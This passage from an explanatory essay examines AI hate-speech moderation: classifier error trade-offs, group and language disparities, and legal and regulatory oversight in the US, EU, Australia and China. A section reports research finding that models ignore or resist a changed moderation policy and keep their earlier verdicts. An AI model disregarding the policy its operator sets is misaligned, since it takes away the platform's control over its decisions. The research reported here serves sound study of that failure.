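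A new system could easily improve on that record. But these figures don't show how well reviewers judged the posts they saw, because many hateful posts may never have reached a reviewer. A company could have improved the results by hiring more reviewers, even if they made decisions in the same way.

### Can a model find hate speech on its own?

Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and several older classifiers on the same tweets. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate, but only by flagging a great many harmless tweets too. No threshold let the older classifiers avoid this trade-off either.

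Hate was even rarer in these tweets than personal attacks are on Wikipedia, averaging 0.29% in each language. At that rate, even if a model caught 90% of the hate and wrongly flagged just 1% of other tweets, almost four in five of its removals would be mistakes. The older classifiers most often went wrong on profane or aggressive tweets that didn't target a protected group. They also flagged tweets that quoted hate rather than expressing it.

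This is strong evidence against letting GPT-5.1 or the older classifiers remove hate speech without human review, but it doesn't show that a hurried reviewer would do better. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet for the answer key, and one of the researchers then checked every tweet that any annotator had called hateful. A single reviewer might have disagreed with that key often, because the annotators' overall kappa was only 0.50. A fair comparison would give ordinary reviewers and a model the same posts under the same conditions and report the results separately for each language and type of violation.

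### Does the model follow the rule it was given?

A model can recognise nasty posts in general without applying the particular rule in its instructions. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested this with three narrow rules. One banned strongly offensive wording, another hostile intent, and the third banned content that showed how to do harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" breaks the intent rule but contains no instructions, so the third rule allows it. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under both rules.

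The next table gives results for the intent rule on website comments, where the wording alone was often not enough to judge a comment. Accuracy is the share of all comments that a model judged correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 52% |

Gemini was the most accurate model, but it missed three-quarters of the violations. Its figures imply that no more than about 11% of the comments broke the rule, so a model that never flagged anything would have been right at least about 89% of the time. A platform that wanted to catch hostile posts would do better with Llama, even though Llama made more mistakes overall.

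Zhang and colleagues also looked at posts that broke either the intent rule or the instructions rule, but not both. Depending on the dataset, GPT-5.2 gave the right answer under both rules for 17% to 53% of these posts, and Gemini did so for 7% to 47%. Tossing a coin for each answer would get both right 25% of the time.

To make the answer key, GPT-4.1 scored each post on six features, such as offensive wording and practical detail, and a formula turned the scores into verdicts. Five people also labelled 200 of the posts. Any two of them agreed on 70% of posts for offensive wording, 71% for intent and 83% for instructions. They agreed with the key slightly more often than with one another, so it is a reasonable guide to how people read these rules. The key still has limits, and some of the models' "errors" on intent may be readings that a careful person would defend.

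Models can also keep giving the same verdict after a platform changes its policy. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, gave two small open models 500 posts from a hate-speech dataset and asked which ones to remove, without supplying a policy. They repeated the test with a more lenient policy and with a stricter one. Under the lenient policy, Llama still removed 49% of the posts it had removed with no policy, and Mistral 27%. Under the strict policy, Llama still allowed 52% of the posts it had allowed with no policy, and Mistral 42%.

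Barreto and colleagues probably overestimate how much models resist a new policy, because they count every unchanged verdict as resistance. They tested the lenient policy on all the posts a model had first removed, and the strict policy on all those it had first allowed. Some of these posts should get the same verdict under the new policy, since even a strict rule against offensive language allows harmless posts. When the researchers trained Mistral on 1,500 examples of the strict policy, the share of posts it still allowed rose to 88%. They count this as more resistance, but Mistral may have learned to allow harmless posts.

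Adding definitions to the instructions doesn't always help. Chance and Chang (2026) tested models on reclaimed slurs in *Policy Over Purpose* and found that no system reliably agreed with members of the communities concerned, and that definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. In other research, the more advanced models handled context much as people did. A platform that edits its policy should still test its model on posts near the changed boundary, because failures there would barely affect an average over all posts.

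### Whose judgements do models match?

Lai and colleagues compared four small open models with annotators from different parts of the world. When they profiled the models using three other datasets, every model was furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. About 22% of the young African men were among the quarter of annotators most like the model, compared with about 29% of the women from Oceania. The young African men were the largest group in the data, so a shortage of them can't explain the gap.

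The gap is modest, and the evidence for it is not fully consistent. All the comparisons used the same set of annotators, so they don't independently confirm one another. When Lai and colleagues instead based the profiles on posts that those annotators had labelled, the groups that agreed most and least with the model varied from model to model. The study gives a platform good reason to check how well its own model agrees with different groups, but the platform can't use it to predict the results.

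The evidence of differences between languages is stronger. GPT-5.1 and the older classifiers did particularly badly in the non-European languages that Tonneau and colleagues tested. They did worse in English than in several other European languages, so plenty of English training text doesn't guarantee good results. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a project that collected abusive posts in fifteen African languages and had native speakers label them. Models' performance varied greatly between languages.

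Many people also mix languages in a single sentence, or write one language in another's script. Most safety evaluations leave such text out, so a platform could get good results in both Hindi and English without knowing how its model handles a mixture of the two. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a study from Singapore, reports that an earlier classifier built for the country's mixture of languages could outperform tools based on large language models. Local knowledge may therefore matter more than model size, at least where someone has collected local examples.

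### Letting models sort and people decide

A model that can't be trusted to remove hate speech can still help reviewers find it. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best older classifier for each language scored as most likely to be hateful. Reviewers could start with those tweets instead of reading at random. The classifier's false alarms would take up reviewers' time but wouldn't remove anyone's tweets.

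Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system, giving priority to tweets that were also attracting attention. With the number of moderators that X reported in 2023, it prevented an average of 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets across six languages, but the results varied widely. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most of the engagement with hateful tweets in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result because it had more tweets and a weaker classifier.

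Preventing 80% of engagement with hate would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages. The maximum fine under the UK's Online Safety Act is 10% of global turnover. These estimates assume that reviewers act soon after a tweet appears and recognise hate correctly, although the study's annotators often disagreed. The researchers tested only text, so the costs would be different for a platform with more video.

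Meta plans to save money by sending fewer decisions to reviewers. In the simulation, platforms reduced people's exposure to hate by paying for more human review, and they needed the most reviewers in languages with many posts or a weak classifier.

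## Who has the right to decide, and who can check?

Meta can send fewer posts to human reviewers without asking anyone, because it owns the platforms. Governments and the people affected by such decisions also claim a say in them. How much say they get, and how much outsiders can find out, depends on the country.

### Three claims to authority

Platform owners appeal to editorial freedom. A newspaper can turn down a letter for any reason, and they argue that a company can likewise decide what kind of forum to run. One site can ban swearing while another welcomes it, and people can pick the one that suits them. The argument is weaker when nearly everyone a person knows uses the same site. Being able to choose a site also doesn't help someone who is the subject of a false story on one they never joined.

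Governments base their claim to decide on their duty to protect people's rights and safety. In a democracy they answer to voters, and they can make a company hand over documents that no user could obtain. They can also act for children and for people who don't use the platform. But politicians have a personal interest in what people read about politics, which makes them poor judges of political posts.

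The people affected by a company's decisions suffer from its mistakes. They often know more than the company, for instance about what a word means in their own community. But someone still has to choose who speaks for them, just as the operator of a jury-learning system has to decide who is on the jury.

### Ranking as speech in the United States

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. Texas banned them from removing, demoting or labelling a post because of the viewpoint it expressed. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, sued both states under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference.

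In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court did not decide whether either law was constitutional. NetChoice had challenged each law as a whole, so the lower courts should have considered all the services the law might cover. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), these could include direct messages, online marketplaces and payment services. The lower courts had looked almost entirely at main feeds, so the justices sent both cases back.

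The majority did explain how the First Amendment applies to feeds such as Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. A company that uses its own content standards to remove, label or order posts is making expressive choices, much like a newspaper editor. A state can't override those choices just because it wants a better balance of views. The majority listed posts that platforms could no longer disfavour under the Texas law, including posts that support Nazi ideology or discourage vaccination. A lawyer for Texas had told the Court that a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but couldn't remove only the posts that supported it.

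The majority rejected Texas's further argument that platforms' feeds express nothing in particular because platforms accept almost everything. It relied on an earlier case in which the organisers of a parade let in nearly every group but kept their right to exclude one.

This reasoning protects whoever writes a platform's rules, whatever the rules contain. Meta's hate-speech policy before January 2025 and the looser one that replaced it would both count as editorial choices. A state could not ban the new policy or bring back the old one just because it preferred a different mix of views.

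Four justices questioned whether the majority should have given its view on main feeds, and Justice Alito called that part of the opinion "nonbinding dicta". But five justices joined the opinion in full, so a lower court that ignored that part would probably expect to be overruled.

### Feeds that follow behaviour

The majority said in a footnote that it was not dealing with feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, suggested that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that just shows each person whatever it predicts they will like.

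Readers disagree about how much the Supreme Court's NetChoice decision leaves open. McBrien (2024), who works for the privacy group EPIC, argues that the Court signalled protection only for curation that enforces a platform's content guidelines (*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*). EFF reads the decision more broadly, as recognising a First Amendment right to moderate social media.

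The footnote is awkward for companies that rank by engagement. Their best answer to the charge of paternalism is that they give users what users' own behaviour shows they want. But the more closely a feed reflects that behaviour, the less it looks like the company's own speech. In X's ranking formula, a model predicts what a reader will do, while X's staff choose the weights and decide which patterns count as "negativity". A court could treat those weights as editorial judgement or as a technical means of giving people what they want, and the Supreme Court provided no test for telling the two apart.

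States have begun to fill this gap with laws. Economic Liberties' *Supreme Court Sends NetChoice Decision Back to Lower Courts* describes New York's 2024 law against targeting children with addictive algorithms and a similar bill in California. The California bill became law, and NetChoice challenged it. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a federal appeals court refused to block the law's limits on personalised feeds for children. It reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works, and that NetChoice couldn't settle this for all its members at once. However, the court blocked a rule on hiding like counts from children.

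Barrett said that if people at a company decide to remove posts that support a particular position and write software to find them, the First Amendment protects that choice even if the software does most of the deleting. She was less sure about a company that simply tells a language model to remove "hateful" content and lets the model decide what that means. A model that applies Meta's detailed policy on hateful conduct seems close to her first case. But models often fail to follow the policy they are given, so a court might have to ask whose judgement a particular removal reflects.

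Calling a feed the company's own speech can also make the company easier to sue. Section 230, a federal law, generally stops people from suing a platform over what its users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court considered a suit by the mother of a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a dangerous stunt from a video that TikTok recommended. The court relied on *Moody* to treat the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. Another appeals court took the opposite view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), treating the ranking of posts as part of publishing what users write.

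Other plaintiffs have avoided this dispute by suing over features such as endless scrolling. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she became addicted to their apps as a child. Such a verdict can cost a company money and encourage other suits, but it doesn't bind other courts or specify how a feed should rank posts.

The Florida and Texas laws also required platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts. The lower courts disagreed about this too, according to the US Supreme Court's summary. One thought explaining millions of decisions a day would be too great a burden, while the other thought platforms could expand their existing complaints process. The justices left that question open as well.

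### What the EU requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does require such explanations. Most of its duties concern how companies reach decisions and what they must disclose. It doesn't define hate speech for platforms, and companies can still write their own rules about lawful posts.

The strictest duties apply to services used each month by at least about 10% of the EU's population. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to this group in August 2026. In the table, the duty to give reasons covers services of any size that host users' posts. The duties on appeals and ranking criteria cover online platforms but exempt small companies, and the rest cover only the largest services.

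| Duty | What a company must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | tell an author why it removed or demoted a post, and whether software made the decision | does not cover posts that rank low for ordinary reasons |
| Appeals | hear complaints free of charge for at least six months, without leaving the decision to software alone | outside dispute bodies can't impose a settlement |
| Ranking criteria | explain the main criteria and why some matter more | does not require numerical weights |
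| Feed without profiling | offer at least one | does not have to be the default |
| Risk assessment | identify and reduce risks to rights, elections, health and children | the company writes the first assessment |
| Data access | give approved researchers data for studying those risks | researchers need approval and a suitable question |

Authors often don't know when a platform has demoted their posts, and the duty to give reasons partly solves this. If a platform demotes a post for breaking its hate-speech rule, it has to tell the author. But if the ranking model puts the post low because it predicts few replies, she gets no explanation, although the effect on her audience may be the same.

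The feed without profiling could also still rank posts by engagement. A platform could stop using each reader's own history and instead show everybody the most popular posts, but popularity is also a measure of engagement.

Risk assessment depends most on disputed values. According to Peers, the largest services must look for "negative effects" on human rights, civic discourse and people's mental well-being. People who disagree about hate speech will disagree about those effects too. A company might count a hostile political post as a harm to civic discourse, while the person who wrote the post considers it a contribution.

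The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to change its practices. It can also accept binding promises from the company instead of fining it.

### How the Commission has used its powers

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty it had imposed under the DSA. It found that X's paid "verified" badge misled users, that X's public archive of adverts was inadequate, and that X had obstructed researchers who wanted public data. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's plan to correct these breaches, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

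Larger fines followed for two online marketplaces. The EU fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest DSA fine at the time, for failing to stop sales of illegal and unsafe products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). Temu was fined €200 million and has since agreed to examine whether its recommender system spreads illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

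None of these three fines depended on whether a lawful post was hateful or deserved a place in a feed. The Commission has come closer to addressing that question in cases that it has settled or that are still open.

In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta made it too hard to report illegal posts and to challenge moderation decisions. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's promises to fix this legally binding, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to comply. Under the commitments, as described in The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and Meta will stop suggesting that they consult a lawyer first. Users who appeal against a removal or demotion will be able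 to explain why in a text box and attach up to three files.

A text box could help a great deal with reclaimed slurs or quoted insults, where the author knows something the reviewer doesn't, but only if someone reads the explanation carefully. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and points out that they leave other problems unsolved, such as wrongful account bans.

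The Commission has also started to test companies' risk assessments against outside evidence. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) quotes the Commission's description of one Meta assessment as "incomplete and arbitrary". Meta had not properly considered outside evidence of how many children under 13 used Facebook and Instagram.

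On 3 December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), people in the EU had seen millions of these adverts billions of times, and the risk had stayed much the same through Meta's first four annual assessments. In March Meta had reported that its AI systems were stopping thousands of scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Both statements can be true, because the number of scams the software caught doesn't show how many it missed. The Commission's suggested remedies include better training and resources for human reviewers, whose work Meta is reducing.

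### TikTok and the case against viewing time

On 6 November 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's "For You" feed draws people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. The finding takes a position on whether behaviour shows what people want. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

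The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to people's explicit preferences and to stop relying on viewing time, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). Officials told reporters that TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. If they are right, engagement ranking is harder to defend on TikTok than on the services in Shirali's model, where users can steer the system towards what they want with a small deliberate signal.

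Investigators examined about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They chose lawful videos that TikTok's rules allowed. They were concerned about repetition, since a video about what someone eats in a day may be harmless on its own but harmful after hundreds like it. A moderation system that judges one post at a time can't detect that kind of harm.

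TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. Outsiders can't yet judge who is right because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret, to stop platforms from learning to pass the tests without changing their feeds. The secrecy is sensible, but it means the public has to trust the regulator instead of the company.

Other research gives the Commission's remedy only partial support. Twitter users didn't want many of the political tweets that engagement ranking chose for them, which suggests that asking people what they want can improve a feed. But hiding toxic posts made some people lonelier and more anxious, so removing content that looks harmful doesn't reliably make people feel better. Neither experiment tested long runs of videos about self-harm or body image.

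TikTok itself had better evidence. In 2022 a 16-year-old American, Chase Nasca, took his own life after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to Martin, an internal TikTok review later revealed that Nasca was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Such an experiment could show how much the changes helped, but outsiders learned of it only because Bloomberg reported on the review.

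In September the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely", a platform could comply by adding a survey prediction with a tiny weight, leaving the order of posts almost unchanged.

### Optional algorithms in Australia, official values in China

Australia's government would leave more of the decision to users. Its "My Feed, My Way" plan of September 2026 would require platforms to offer everyone over 16 a choice between personalised recommendations and posts from accounts they follow. *Australia Makes Social Media Algorithms Optional* (Jungco, 2026) reports that companies would have to tell new and existing users about the choice, with penalties of up to AU$109.2 million.

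The default will matter because few people change default settings. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, describes the algorithm as something users would opt into, while Jungco describes a choice between two feeds. Under the first design, most people would probably get a chronological feed. Under the second, the result would depend on how each platform presented the options.

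Platforms reply that people say they prefer a chronological feed but always use it less. Hutchinson asks whether less use would be a bad thing. That depends on whether time spent measures the benefit people get, which defenders and critics of engagement ranking already dispute. Switching to a chronological feed may also have only a modest effect on existing users' politics. When Gauthier and colleagues turned off X's algorithm, users' political views barely changed, probably because they still followed the accounts it had shown them.

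Like the Australian plan, China's rules for recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, let users turn off personalised recommendations. But they also require companies to uphold "mainstream values" and to give content that reflects those values a prominent place, such as on home pages and trending lists. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the state.

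A Chinese user who turns personalisation off still sees pages that the company has arranged to suit official values. Her choice affects whether the company uses her history, but not whose idea of a good post determines what else she sees. The rules give that say to the people whom political posts are most likely to criticise.

### The Oversight Board

Meta must restore or remove an individual post as the Oversight Board decides, unless doing so would break the law. The Board can only make recommendations about Meta's wider policy. Meta must reply to these publicly within 60 days but can decline them.

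In January 2021, in one of its first cases, the Board reviewed the automated removal of a Brazilian user's Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms. Instagram's software had removed the post because it showed nipples, although Instagram's rules allowed this for raising awareness. The Board asked the company to tell users when software had removed their posts, and to audit a sample of automated removals for mistakes. The Board could correct the decision about this one post, but it could only recommend changes to help other users whose posts the software had wrongly removed.

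The Board's decision of March 2026 concerned a fabricated video that appeared to show an attack on Israel. Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, describes Meta's responses to the Board's seven recommendations. Meta declined to write a separate rule for AI-generated content and said it was already following another recommendation. It said it had partly implemented three, including one on better detection tools, and was still assessing whether the last two were feasible.

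Mansour, who co-chairs the Board, says Meta has implemented 75% of all the Board's recommendations in full or in part since 2021. That is considerable influence for a body that can't force Meta to adopt them. But a small change to a help page counts the same as a new policy in that figure, and the extent of partial implementation can vary widely. Mansour also complains that a few earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years.

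The Board is best suited to deciding what a rule means in a hard case and explaining why. It is less suited to finding out whether a classifier makes more mistakes about one group than another, because that requires a large sample of posts rather than a single one.

### What a citizens' panel could decide

A citizens' panel would give the people affected more say in the decision. An organiser recruits people who roughly represent a population, gives them background material and lets them question experts and discuss the issue before they vote. Meta tried something similar in 2022, when it and Stanford University brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Meta chose the topic and remained free to ignore the results.

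Panels seem better suited to general trade-offs than to individual posts. In the earlier example about personal attacks on Wikipedia, the lower threshold catches 300 more attacks than the higher one but also makes 1,782 more mistakes, or about six for each extra attack caught. Ordinary people can discuss whether that is worth it without knowing how the classifier works.

A representative panel would still give small minorities few votes, and this left Black and LGB users with less protection in Chen and Lee's simulations. An organiser could recruit more people from the groups that are attacked, but would then have to defend that choice to everyone else. A panel's decision binds a company only if the company promises in advance to accept it or a law requires the company to do so.

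### What an outsider can find out

Anyone who wants to challenge a moderation system needs to know how people's judgements entered it. The table shows what the law requires companies to publish about five parts of that process.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | no general duty | public rules and the reason for a removal, but not reviewers' internal instructions | the general principles of the algorithm |
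| Annotators | no general duty | number of moderators for each EU language and their qualifications | no |
| Aggregation rule | no general duty | no | no |
| Weights | no general duty | main criteria and why some matter more | a general description |
| Error rates | no general duty | estimates for automated tools, by EU language | no |

Companies can publish more than the law requires, as X did when it published its weights. Under Australia's plan, as Jungco describes it, users would learn which feeds they can choose, but the plan would not supply the information for any of these rows. The Oversight Board can question Meta about a case and publish some of the answers.

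Even in the EU, an outsider can't learn who labelled the examples that trained a classifier, how many people saw each post or what happened when they disagreed. The staffing figures cover people who moderate posts, but the annotators may be different people at a different company. The duties also fall on platforms rather than on the firms that supply them with classifiers. Jigsaw could therefore supply Perspective's scores to a website without publishing the labelling instructions behind them.

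Error rates by language would expose a model that worked well in German and badly in Maltese, but they don't reveal differences between people who share a language. Suppose 95% of the harmless posts in a language are in its standard form and a classifier wrongly flags 2% of them, while the other 5% are in a minority dialect and it wrongly flags 10%. The platform would report an error rate of 2.4%, and readers couldn't tell from that figure that harmless posts in the dialect were five times as likely to be flagged. The duty also covers only the EU's official languages, which excludes posts in Sinhala or Urdu.

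Researchers could measure such gaps themselves if they had a sample of removed posts, the classifier's score for each, and people from the groups concerned to judge them. Public data omits removed posts, so researchers can't use it to count how many harmless ones a platform took down. Approved researchers in the EU can request non-public data if they are studying one of the risks in the Act. Over-removal that falls mainly on one minority should qualify, since it concerns freedom of expression and discrimination.

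A platform could make much of this unnecessary by publishing a short record for each classifier. The record would contain the annotators' instructions, how the platform recruited them, how many labelled each post, how it combined their answers and where it set the threshold. It would also give error rates for the main groups that posts target, using labels from members of those groups as one standard for judging errors. The platform could publish all of this without accepting anyone else's definition of hate.

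Companies have some good reasons to withhold details. Spammers could use a published threshold to write posts that score just below it, and detailed information about annotators could identify them. A company could avoid both problems by publishing its instructions and group-level results and sharing the rest only with auditors. Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse for hiding the instructions. Meta already publishes a long version of its rules, and a competitor would gain little from learning how many people labelled each post.

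### When oversight becomes censorship

Critics object that a state with power over ranking will use it to suppress speech. The majority in *Moody* thought few dangers to free expression were greater than a government changing private speech to achieve "its own conception of speech nirvana". Texas said it wanted more balance, but a government that favoured the other side could say the same. A regulator can also suppress speech without ordering a company to remove anything. If it can fine the company 6% of its turnover over a vague risk to civic discourse, the company may demote lawful posts to be safe, and there will be no order to challenge.

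EU officials answer that the TikTok case is "not about removing content". This is only a partial reply, because ranking can matter as much as removal. A rule that makes a feed show fewer videos about sadness reduces how many people see lawful speech on that subject.

A better reply is to distinguish between kinds of government power. A government that requires companies to give reasons, hear appeals, share data with researchers and publish error rates isn't choosing which opinions people see. These duties can even protect speech, since someone who knows why her post disappeared can argue to get it back. At the other extreme, the Chinese rules specify the values that companies must promote. The Commission's demand that TikTok rely less on viewing time falls in between. It doesn't favour one opinion over another, but it replaces the company's view of what people want with the Commission's.

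The regulator's power also has limits. Peers writes that a platform can be banned under the DSA essentially only if it refuses to remove illegal content, and that a ban involves a court. Companies can also challenge the Commission's decisions, and Amazon and Zalando have appealed after losing their first cases over whether the strictest rules apply to them. These safeguards mainly protect companies. A person whose lawful videos reach fewer people after a regulator demands a new ranking may never find out why, and EU courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue under the DSA.
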